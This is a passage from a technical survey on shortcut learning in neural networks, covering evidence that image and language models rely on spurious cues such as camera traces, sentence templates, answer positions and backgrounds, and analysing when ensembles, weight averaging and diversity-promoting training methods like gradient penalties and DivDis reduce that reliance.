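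Researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an image encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject. In the easier version, every candidate came from the other type of camera, so camera type gave no hint. In the harder version, the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, so matching by camera type favored the wrong candidates. All the encoders did worse in the harder version, where one that had been nearly perfect in the easier version could fall below 85%. Encoders trained on captions were affected most.

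Reversing a cue this way isolates its effect better than comparing groups of patients does, because the scene stays the same. But it tests only cues that someone already suspects, and it measures a worst case. When Ramos and colleagues varied image processing at random instead, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with uniform processing.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace the sensitivity to the training data. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether such links matter, they gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting and applied it to a varying share of the class's training images.

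When the link was strong, the network became less accurate on ordinary test images and more accurate on test images with the same link. It also got better at detecting resizing and the camera's make, which nobody had manipulated, so it had apparently learned to use low-level traces in general. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The networks trained on the set with the strongest link between topic and camera settings were misled most by the camera.

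The natural links in ImageNet are far weaker than the strongest artificial ones, and their effect is mild. Training on blurred, recolored and grey images made a network less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The reduced sensitivity may not explain this gain, since blurring and removing color could help with sketches for other reasons.

### Editing a cue out of a text

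In text, researchers can make a counterfactual edit, which removes a suspected cue and leaves the rest of the example nearly unchanged. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for cues and the edits, and applied the method to classifiers trained on MultiNLI, an entailment benchmark.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One might check whether the two sentences in an example share more than two words. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if statistical tests link it to a particular label and a second sample confirms the link. After they removed duplicates and faulty code, ten of the 625 proposed patterns remained.

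A classifier may not use a pattern that is linked to a label in the data, so GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, the classifier depends on the pattern.

This test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a widely used language network, and six for RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining. Removing the word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed the test for both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model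 uses it. However, the pattern may have been too rare to confirm, since it occurs in only 1% of contradictions and its average drop of 7.4 points was about the same as for some patterns that passed.

Relying on word overlap lowers accuracy on HANS, a test set where two sentences can share most of their words without one entailing the other. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge". BERT scored over 80% on MultiNLI but 52.4% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS.

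Counterfactual edits have limits too. UNMASK misses shortcuts that can't be expressed in a short piece of code, such as writing style. An edit may also change more than the cue it targets. One edit often removes several cues, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of each. In an audit of 100 edits, six changed the correct label.

Editing a cue out of the text also can't show whether the cue is spurious. In a dataset of online comments, UNMASK treats insults such as "idiot" as a spurious sign of toxicity, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly regard words like "awful" in film reviews as part of the task.

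Other detection methods do not require anyone to name the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that assume the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature and that some examples lack the shortcut. One trains a deliberately weak network and treats whatever it learns as a likely shortcut. If the correlation is complete, there are no exceptions to reveal the shortcut. Radiologists have also used heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced the answer to spot a classifier's reliance on markers and arrows in lung images. Heatmaps would be less useful for a JPEG trace, which is spread over the whole picture.

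### Sentence templates and answer positions

Large language models can learn to associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. When they asked for the same facts using a template from another subject area, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the 13-billion-parameter model. When they kept the familiar template but replaced key words with antonyms, changing the prompt's meaning, both models still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time.

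Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o when the template was unfamiliar. This evidence is weaker because they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't, then replaced some of the words with synonyms. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a similar one, so some gap would appear whatever the cause. They also call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether its training data included these templates.

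An answer's position in a list is an easier cue to control. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They repeated the test for each position, placing every correct answer there. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. For a model unaffected by position, the difference would be close to zero.

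| Model | Direct answer | With five examples | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

In English, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of answer position for almost every model. The largest value in the table may come partly from the prompt, whose five examples may not have spread the correct answers evenly over the positions. GPT-5.2's result in Chinese is too large to be chance for a test of 1,425 questions. A low score shows only that position has little effect, and the model may still be getting its answers from some other cue in the options.

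### Backgrounds and missing images

Modern image classifiers still rely on backgrounds, as in the example of the cow on the beach. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, ranging from closely related to unrelated. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on unrelated backgrounds than on closely related ones. Pasting can't explain the difference, because the images at both ends of the range were made in the same way. When the object was missing, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

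One network misclassified some images even though many parts of each image supported the correct class. Bersch and colleagues used this information to re-rank the network's answers and recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, but they measured the gain on the same images they had used to develop the method. Like the networks that represented the vehicle but classified by the digit, this network had information about the core feature that its answers did not reflect.

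Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that could come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day in a question about the weather. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue and kept 124 cues, each of which lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

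OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was not one of the three, scored 85.5% on ordinary questions but 50.0% on the generated images with the cue. On the original images it scored 29.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These numbers don't measure how often cues mislead o3 in normal use, because Yang and colleagues selected the original images on the basis of GPT-4o's failures. The ordinary questions also differed from those about the images with the cue, so the cue may not account for the whole gap.

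Models can also answer questions about images without using the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced the four wrong answers with irrelevant options, its accuracy fell to 20%, so the original wrong answers had been helping it guess. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data.

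Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) substituted images in 60 clinical questions in Italian and found that accuracy fell by 2.4 to 27.9 points, depending on the model. In this second test, a small drop is the bad sign, because it means the model hardly used the image.

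### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

The results on answer position are the best evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts. Averaged over four ways of prompting in English, the gap between positions was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Most of that improvement had appeared by 8 billion parameters, where one model's gap was 5.4 points. Reasoning may matter more than size, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position when it reasoned at length before answering. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better on their stricter tests, but the gains were modest.

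Other results show no benefit from size. The OLMo-2 model with 13 billion parameters depended on templates about as much as the one with 1 billion. On Yang and colleagues' generated images with misleading cues, Llama 3.2 scored 38.1% with 90 billion parameters and 42.6% with 11 billion. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that they placed the correct answers unevenly across positions, with no consistent improvement in larger models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' outputs during training, and found that position affected all of them too.

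More pretraining can remove one shortcut and leave another. RoBERTa did much better than BERT when word overlap was misleading. But its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was lower (55.7% against BERT's 59.0%) because it still associated mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts, as the camera experiments showed.

Some of the remaining shortcuts are subtle, and others are obvious. People can't see most camera traces, and an English-only test would have missed GPT-5.2's problem with answer positions. Unusual backgrounds still mislead modern image classifiers, though they are as obvious a cue as any in Waterbirds. None of the language models in these studies is newer than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4, so the results may not hold for the latest ones.

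Training on many different shortcuts may help more than increasing model size. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on some of their generated images, which raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not seen. Its performance on ordinary questions dropped by about 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had helped it answer some of them correctly.

Choosing a different architecture doesn't avoid the problem. Unrelated backgrounds lowered the accuracy of all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, and a misleading camera lowered the accuracy of all 47 encoders that Ramos and colleagues tested, even though these networks differ widely in design and training.

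## Why ordinary ensembles tend to share a shortcut

An ordinary ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Averaging the networks' outputs, or taking a majority vote, usually raises accuracy because the networks make partly different mistakes. Neither method can correct a mistake that all the networks make, such as calling a cow in the desert a camel.

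### Which errors averaging removes

A standard decomposition makes this precise. For an ensemble that averages the outputs of M networks, the expected squared error on an input is

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

The bias is the difference between the correct output and the average output over all possible training runs. The variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how much two members of an ensemble deviate from it together. Adding members shrinks the scatter they don't share, but the bias stays the same and the covariance remains even in an infinitely large ensemble.

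Suppose the correct output for a cow is 1. For a cow in the desert, the average output over training runs is 0.1, with a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.03 between runs. A single network then has an expected squared error of 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, and an ensemble of ten has 0.841. For a blurry picture of a cow in a pasture, which only some runs get wrong, suppose the average output is 0.9, with the same variance and a covariance of 0.005. An ensemble of ten then reduces the expected squared error from 0.05 to 0.0185.

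Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, connect these terms to kinds of distribution shift. They show that if networks have almost no bias on the source, their bias on the target comes from inputs whose correct label has changed and from inputs that never occur at the source. When the correlation is complete, a cow in the desert never occurs at the source. For very wide networks, and under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that variance grows as the target inputs become less like the source inputs. They conclude that averaging helps when only the look of the pictures changes, such as their style, and fails when a spurious correlation breaks. As they expected, it failed on digits whose link between color and label was reversed in the test data.

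A shortcut can also appear as variance instead of bias. If half of all training runs learned the background and half learned the animal, the difference between them would be variance, and averaging would reduce it. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the seed can change how a network behaves under distribution shift. The value of an ordinary ensemble therefore depends on whether the seed affects which feature a network learns.

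### Equal and unequal features

Shah and colleagues tested this with two synthetic datasets. In the first, every coordinate was a 5-slab, so all the features were equally simple and equally predictive. Single networks overfitted the deliberately small training set and scored about 75% on test data. Networks with different starting weights relied on different coordinates. Averaging five of them raised accuracy by about 15 points, and averaging ten by about 20.

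The second dataset again combined a noisy linear coordinate with 7-slabs that predicted every label. The noise now affected half the examples instead of 10%, so the linear coordinate alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Every network still relied on the linear coordinate, and they all misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75%, no better than a single network.

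The test data in both cases came from the training distribution, so the experiment did not measure failure under a shift. But the members had learned nearly the same boundary, so a shift in the linear coordinate would affect them all. Part of the gain on the first dataset came from averaging out the overfitting. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles in practice may improve accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as color and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape.

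Other experiments by Shah and colleagues show that the starting weights matter little when one feature is simpler. Making the random weights ten times smaller or larger had no effect on which feature the networks used. They then started training from points between a random network and a network that already used the 7-slabs. From any point up to halfway, the trained network used only the linear coordinate. Even a network that relied fully on the slabs at the start came to use the linear coordinate as well. A random seed never starts a network nearly that close to using the complex features.

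Ensembles that classify photographs show some evidence of the same redundancy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trained many small classifiers on top of one network's features. When they all used the same subset of the data, adding more classifiers soon stopped helping, which suggests that they had learned redundant features.

### Voting when most members are wrong

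In a task with two labels, majority voting can make a shared weakness worse. Suppose five members each classify 10% of the examples that break the shortcut correctly. This is close to the worst-group accuracy of 7.0% that a single ERM model had on Waterbirds-CC. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

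If each member is right 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five members is right about 0.9% of the time, and that of eleven members 0.03%. If all the members made identical errors, the vote would still be right 10% of the time, so independent errors, which are normally desirable in an ensemble, are harmful here.

Average accuracy would hide the harm that voting does on examples that break the shortcut. Suppose each of five members is right on 90% of the examples that follow the shortcut and 10% of those that break it, with independent errors within each group. A majority vote is then right on 99.1% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. If 5% of all examples break the shortcut, voting still raises average accuracy from 86% to 94%.

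*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that a majority vote does at least as well on a group as the average member if the ensemble is competent on that group. Roughly, this means its members are more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong. When errors are independent, the ensemble is competent if every member is right on more than half of the group, and not if every member is right on less than half. On two medical imaging datasets, no group met the condition when the required recall (the share of positive cases that a member has to detect) was below 50%.

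Exceptions in the training data can bring members over this threshold. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted every image classified 60% of the worst group correctly. Five such networks with independent errors would reach 68%. Real networks share many errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, argue that diversity has to be traded off against bias and variance, and that maximising it is a mistake. They derived exact decompositions of squared error, cross-entropy and some other losses in which diversity has its own term. No such decomposition exists for the plain error rate, where the effect of diversity depends on the distribution of the labels.

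### A shortcut of adjustable difficulty

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested ordinary ensembles on a shortcut that could be made gradually harder to learn. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs and gave each of the ten digits its own set of N backgrounds. The background fully predicted the digit, but a network could exploit this only by memorising 10N photographs. In the main test, each digit appeared on backgrounds that had belonged to other digits.

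With very small sets of backgrounds, almost every answer matched the background and the ensemble did not help. With four backgrounds per digit, accuracy was 37.5% for one network and 42.1% for an ensemble of eight. With eight backgrounds, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and reduced the share of answers that matched the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91%. The ensemble therefore helped most when the shortcut was hard enough that single networks were usually right, much as the vote calculation suggests.

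These results came from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, the gain at eight backgrounds disappeared, with one network scoring about 38% and an ensemble of eight scoring about 37%. Hidayat also found that, with 16 backgrounds per digit, a single larger network was 25 points more accurate than an ensemble of two networks with about as many weights in total. This is a student project on small networks and artificial images, so it is only weak evidence about practical systems.

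### When two wrong models give a right answer

The vote calculation assumes two labels. With more labels, the average of the members' predictions can be right even when every member is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, cows stand on grass, camels have brown fur, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass.

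Suppose two models both use the animal's shape, which adds 1 to the score for "dog". One also uses the background, which adds 1.5 to "cow", and the other uses the fur, which adds 1.5 to "camel".

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each model gives its highest score to a different wrong label, but both score "dog" high enough that it comes first when their scores are averaged. A vote would have failed because it counts only each model's top label.

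This requires at least three classes, because with two, both models would favor the same wrong class, and so would their average. The models also have to use different spurious features that point to different wrong classes. If both used the background, "cow" would keep its score of 1.5. Finally, each model needs some evidence for the true class from a core feature, though not necessarily the same one. If the models ignored shape completely, as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the vehicle, "dog" would score 0.

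The two models must also be about equally confident. If the fur model's scores were three times as large, the averages would be 2 for "dog", 0.75 for "cow" and 2.25 for "camel", and the ensemble would repeat that model's mistake.

Lin and colleagues generalised the example to three classes and many features. Suppose each model uses two core features and three spurious ones, and each spurious feature points to each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.3. Ignoring ties, one model fails only if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which happens 2 · 0.3³ = 5.4% of the time. Averaging two models with no features in common gives four core features and six spurious ones. This ensemble fails only if at least five of the six spurious features point to the same wrong class and none points to the correct class, which happens about 1% of the time.

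In simulations that included ties, single models were 86.6% accurate and the ensemble was 97.4% accurate. The ensemble was 94.0% accurate when its two models shared one core feature and one spurious feature.

This is consistent with the claim that averaging leaves bias unchanged, because that claim is about the scores, while classification depends only on which score is highest. The average in the table still gives "cow" a score of 0.75 that it should not have, so the scores remain biased. Also, if chance decides whether a network uses background or fur, the difference between the two networks is variance, which averaging does reduce.

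Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with 32 colored patches. In training, the color of every patch was perfectly correlated with the digit. In one test, each patch had an 80% chance of getting a random color. Accuracy was 49.3% for one network, 56.0% for an average of two, and 64.9% for an average of 16. Networks with different seeds relied on different patches. When they gave all 32 patches in an image the same color, leaving only one shortcut, accuracy was 27.9% for one network and 27.8% for 16.

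A network that used only color in this second version would be right 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of the time, so the networks had apparently learned nothing useful about the digit's shape. The gain with many patches doesn't require learning shape either. Each patch still showed the correct color 28% of the time and any particular wrong color only 8% of the time, so combining more patches helps. An ensemble can therefore benefit from diverse shortcuts that still work some of the time. Combining patches would not help if they were all random or all pointed to the same wrong digit.

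### Averaging weights

Another way to combine networks is to average their weights, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. This works only if the members' weights are close together. Ramé and colleagues show that the result approximates an average of the outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the weights. In practice, the members usually start from the same pretrained network. Averaging two networks trained from scratch with different starting weights often gives accuracy close to random guessing.

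Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, a popular method that averages the weights of CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned pictures, with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. They compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on five test sets that cover the same kind of task with different images, including sketches.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
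| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |

WiSE-FT correctly classified a substantial share of the images that both of its members got wrong. The reverse, where both members were right and the combination was wrong, happened on only about 0.5% of the images in each test set. Heatmaps of a few images also suggested that the two members used different features.

Unequal confidence reduced the benefit, as in the dog example. On one difficult test set, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues reduced overconfidence by softening the training labels and blending pairs of images during fine-tuning. WiSE-FT's average on the five test sets then rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

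*Model Stock* (2024) explains WiSE-FT differently. The weights from different fine-tuning runs scatter around a center, and moving partway back towards the pretrained weights brings a network closer to that center. This account does not involve spurious features, but both it and Lin and colleagues' explanation could be partly right.

WiSE-FT is poor evidence for ordinary ensembles because its members differ in far more than their random seed. One learned from captions, and the other went on to learn from ImageNet labels. Ramé and colleagues also had to add variety. They fine-tuned networks from the same starting point with different learning rates, regularisation and image distortions, then averaged the weights. The averaged network outperformed earlier methods on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks for new domains, but their analysis predicts no such gain when a spurious correlation no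 longer holds.

Averaging models' weights can beat averaging their outputs because it puts more emphasis on features the models share. In Lin and colleagues' simplified model, averaging outputs counts a shared feature twice as much as one that only one member learned, and averaging weights counts it four times as much. In a simulation where two models shared four core features and one spurious feature, averaging weights gave 99.9% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for averaging outputs. The same arithmetic would amplify a shortcut that both models had learned.

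### Effects on worse-off groups

Recent studies disagree about whether ordinary ensembles help the groups on which single networks perform worst. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays and combined them into ensembles of ten. The ensembles were always more accurate than their average member, but they often helped the group that was already better off.

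The largest effect appeared when the networks predicted whether a person in a photograph was at least 40. Ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases detected by 1.7 points. Some other gaps narrowed, for example by 0.7 points between age groups when the task was to identify gender. The changes were smaller still on X-rays. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in how much the members disagree about each group. A group gains little if the members make the same predictions for it, as they would if they shared a shortcut.

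Claucich, Hooker and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025). They trained 20 networks per setting and found that ensembles improved accuracy for every group, usually most for the group with lower accuracy. On CelebA, where accuracy was lower for men, ensembling raised it by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. On chest X-rays, where accuracy was slightly lower for women, ensembling raised women's accuracy by 4.4% in relative terms, enough to overtake men's.

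Claucich and colleagues first balanced CelebA so that blond and non-blond men and women were equally common. This removed the known spurious correlation between gender and hair color, so their result does not show that an ensemble can overcome it. They made one group in their synthetic data harder to classify by giving it random label errors or a different decision boundary, and averaging can smooth out the varied mistakes networks make on noisy labels. Schweighofer and colleagues did not isolate a shortcut either. In both studies, most changes were a few points at most, far smaller than the gap between groups in a typical shortcut benchmark.

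Rystrøm and colleagues conclude from this mixed record that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to bring improvements. In their own method, every member must reach a minimum recall for each group on held-out data before it can vote. This check requires group labels and held-out examples from every group. When the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, the source data contain no examples that break the shortcut, so the members cannot be checked this way.

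## Training models to differ on purpose

When one feature is much simpler than the others, networks trained from different random seeds tend to rely on that same feature. Some methods therefore add a loss term that penalizes models for being too similar. Each model still has to fit the labels, so it can reduce this penalty only by finding another way to fit them. Teney and colleagues proposed such a method in 2021. In 2022, Lee and colleagues proposed DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree*, by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, introduced D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training).

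| | Gradient penalty | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled source | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Labelled source, unlabelled data from another distribution, ideally the target |
| Penalises | Input gradients that point the same way | Predictions that are statistically dependent | Predictions that agree |
| Training order | All models at once | All heads at once | One model after another |
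| Output | 8 to 96 classifiers | One network, usually with 2 heads | Usually 2 networks |

All three methods return several hypotheses, and the user must then choose among them. Most of the accuracies below are for the best hypothesis, chosen using labelled data from outside the source distribution. These accuracies show whether the method found a good hypothesis, but not how easily a user could identify it.

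### Penalising similar gradients

A classifier's input gradient shows how its score responds to a small change in each part of the input. If a network uses the digit in an image and ignores the vehicle, the gradient is large on the digit's pixels and close to zero on the vehicle's. Teney and colleagues compare two classifiers by taking the dot product of their gradients at each training example, and they minimise

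Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here R(gᵢ) is the ordinary training loss of classifier i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector hₖ is the k-th training example, either as raw pixels or as features from a pretrained network that all the classifiers share. Each gradient is the gradient of the classifier's highest score.

The penalty applies only at training points, where the classifiers give the same answers anyway. Its effect on other inputs follows from a first-order approximation around a nearby training point:

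g(h) ≈ g(h_train) + (h − h_train) · ∇g(h_train)

The labels force the first term to be nearly the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the gradient, so classifiers with different gradients make increasingly different predictions as the input moves away from the training data.

The earlier two-input example shows this. The first input is the ground, the second is the animal's shape, and the training points are a cow at (4, 1) and a camel at (−4, −1). A classifier with weights (0.25, 0) uses only the ground, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the shape. Both give the training cow a score of 1. Each classifier's gradient equals its weights, so the dot product of the two gradients is 0. For two copies of the maximum-margin classifier, which has weights (4, 1)/17, the dot product is 1/17.

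A cow in the desert is at (−4, 1), a shift of (−8, 0) from the training cow. The first classifier's score changes by −8 × 0.25 = −2, from 1 to −1, and the second classifier's score stays at 1. So the two classifiers disagree about the desert cow, although training used no pictures of desert cows, labelled or unlabelled.

Penalising similar weights would not have the same effect, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights and leaves its function unchanged.

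Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages, which extend the stacked digit-and-vehicle images to a grid of four blocks. Each collage contains a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a small photograph (CIFAR-10). In training, all four blocks predict the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one block still predicts the label, and the other three are random. A model scores well above 50% on a test set only if it uses that one block. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection.

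| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this block predictive in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

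Without the penalty, all 32 models used the digit alone. With it, each of the five runs produced models for all four blocks, and each model was typically good at only one. The last row estimates the highest accuracy this small network could reach, and the penalty recovered much of it. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs and had helped on CelebA, left accuracy at about 50% on the three harder blocks. This fits the earlier observation that equalising margins works only if the training data contains exceptions, which the collages lack.

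The gains on photographs were smaller. In one dataset, the networks had to recognise activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on climbing on rock. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1%, but spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests a model on a visual style absent from training, the best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

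### Different gradients from the same feature

Two models can have orthogonal gradients and still rely on the same feature. Suppose two pixels inside a digit are always either both dark or both light. A model that uses only the first pixel and a model that uses only the second have a gradient dot product of 0, yet they give the same answer for every real image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the number of orthogonal models grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so large images allow many such duplicates.

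Teney and colleagues had this problem when they trained models one at a time. Each new model used another pixel of the digit, and none used a different block. Training all the models together, with a penalty on every pair, worked much better.

Lee and colleagues found with their own implementation that image size also matters. On the original collages of 16 × 16 pixels, the best of 16 models scored 86.3% on house numbers and 65.9% on clothing. On collages of 32 × 32 pixels, those scores fell to 49.6% and 52.0%. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty with only two classifiers on pairs of stacked digits, and neither learned the harder digit well. They acknowledge that more classifiers might have helped.

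Comparing gradients on the features of a pretrained network reduces the number of dimensions, which should make duplicate classifiers less likely. But the classifiers can then use only the information that network kept. If it discarded the core feature, no penalty on the later layers can recover it.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) replaces the penalty with a constraint that forces the models to be independent, then distills the features those models learn into a single model. This version needs fewer models than the penalty-based one.

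Comparing gradients predates its use against shortcuts. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two models locally independent at a point if moving in the direction that raises one model's output fastest leaves the other's unchanged. They penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. A plain dot product can fall further if the gradients point in opposite directions.

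Adding a little random noise to an input changes both models' outputs, and the correlation between these changes equals the cosine of the angle between the models' gradients. The squared cosine is therefore the squared correlation, and orthogonal gradients make the changes independent.

Ross and colleagues trained small networks on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and tested them on the other half. On the Ionosphere dataset, an ensemble trained with different random seeds had an AUC of 0.87 and one trained with the penalty had 0.96, but on Sonar both had 0.81. When the researchers predicted deaths in hospital from 1,000 patient records, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. With over a million records it made no difference, which suggests that the penalty helps most when many different models fit the data.

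The same penalty can act inside a single network. A vision transformer processes an image with several attention heads, parallel components that each combine information from different parts of the image. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) used the penalty to make the heads' gradients orthogonal. Each image stacked a digit and a vehicle, which matched in 90% of the training images. On test images where the digit no longer predicted the vehicle, the penalty raised accuracy from 56.9% to 62.3%. Keeping only the best head, chosen with labelled validation data from the shifted distribution, gave 64.4% without the penalty and 70.1% with it. The heads therefore specialised to some extent even without the penalty, and more with it. On Waterbirds, the penalty on its own raised accuracy by only half a point.

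### Independent predictions on target data

DivDis compares predictions on unlabelled target pictures, so two heads that use different pixels of the same digit gain nothing if they give the same answers. At each step, the shared network receives a batch of labelled source pictures and a batch of unlabelled target pictures. Lee and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

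The first term is each head's cross-entropy loss on the source labels. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the target batch, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target pictures for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately.

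Suppose both heads are fully confident and each labels half of the target pictures "cow" and half "camel". If the heads are identical, both label the same half "cow" and the other half "camel", so the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It is also 0.693 nats if the heads always disagree, because each head's label still determines the other's. If the heads are independent, each of the four label combinations covers 0.25 of the pictures, so every logarithm is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0 and the mutual information is 0.

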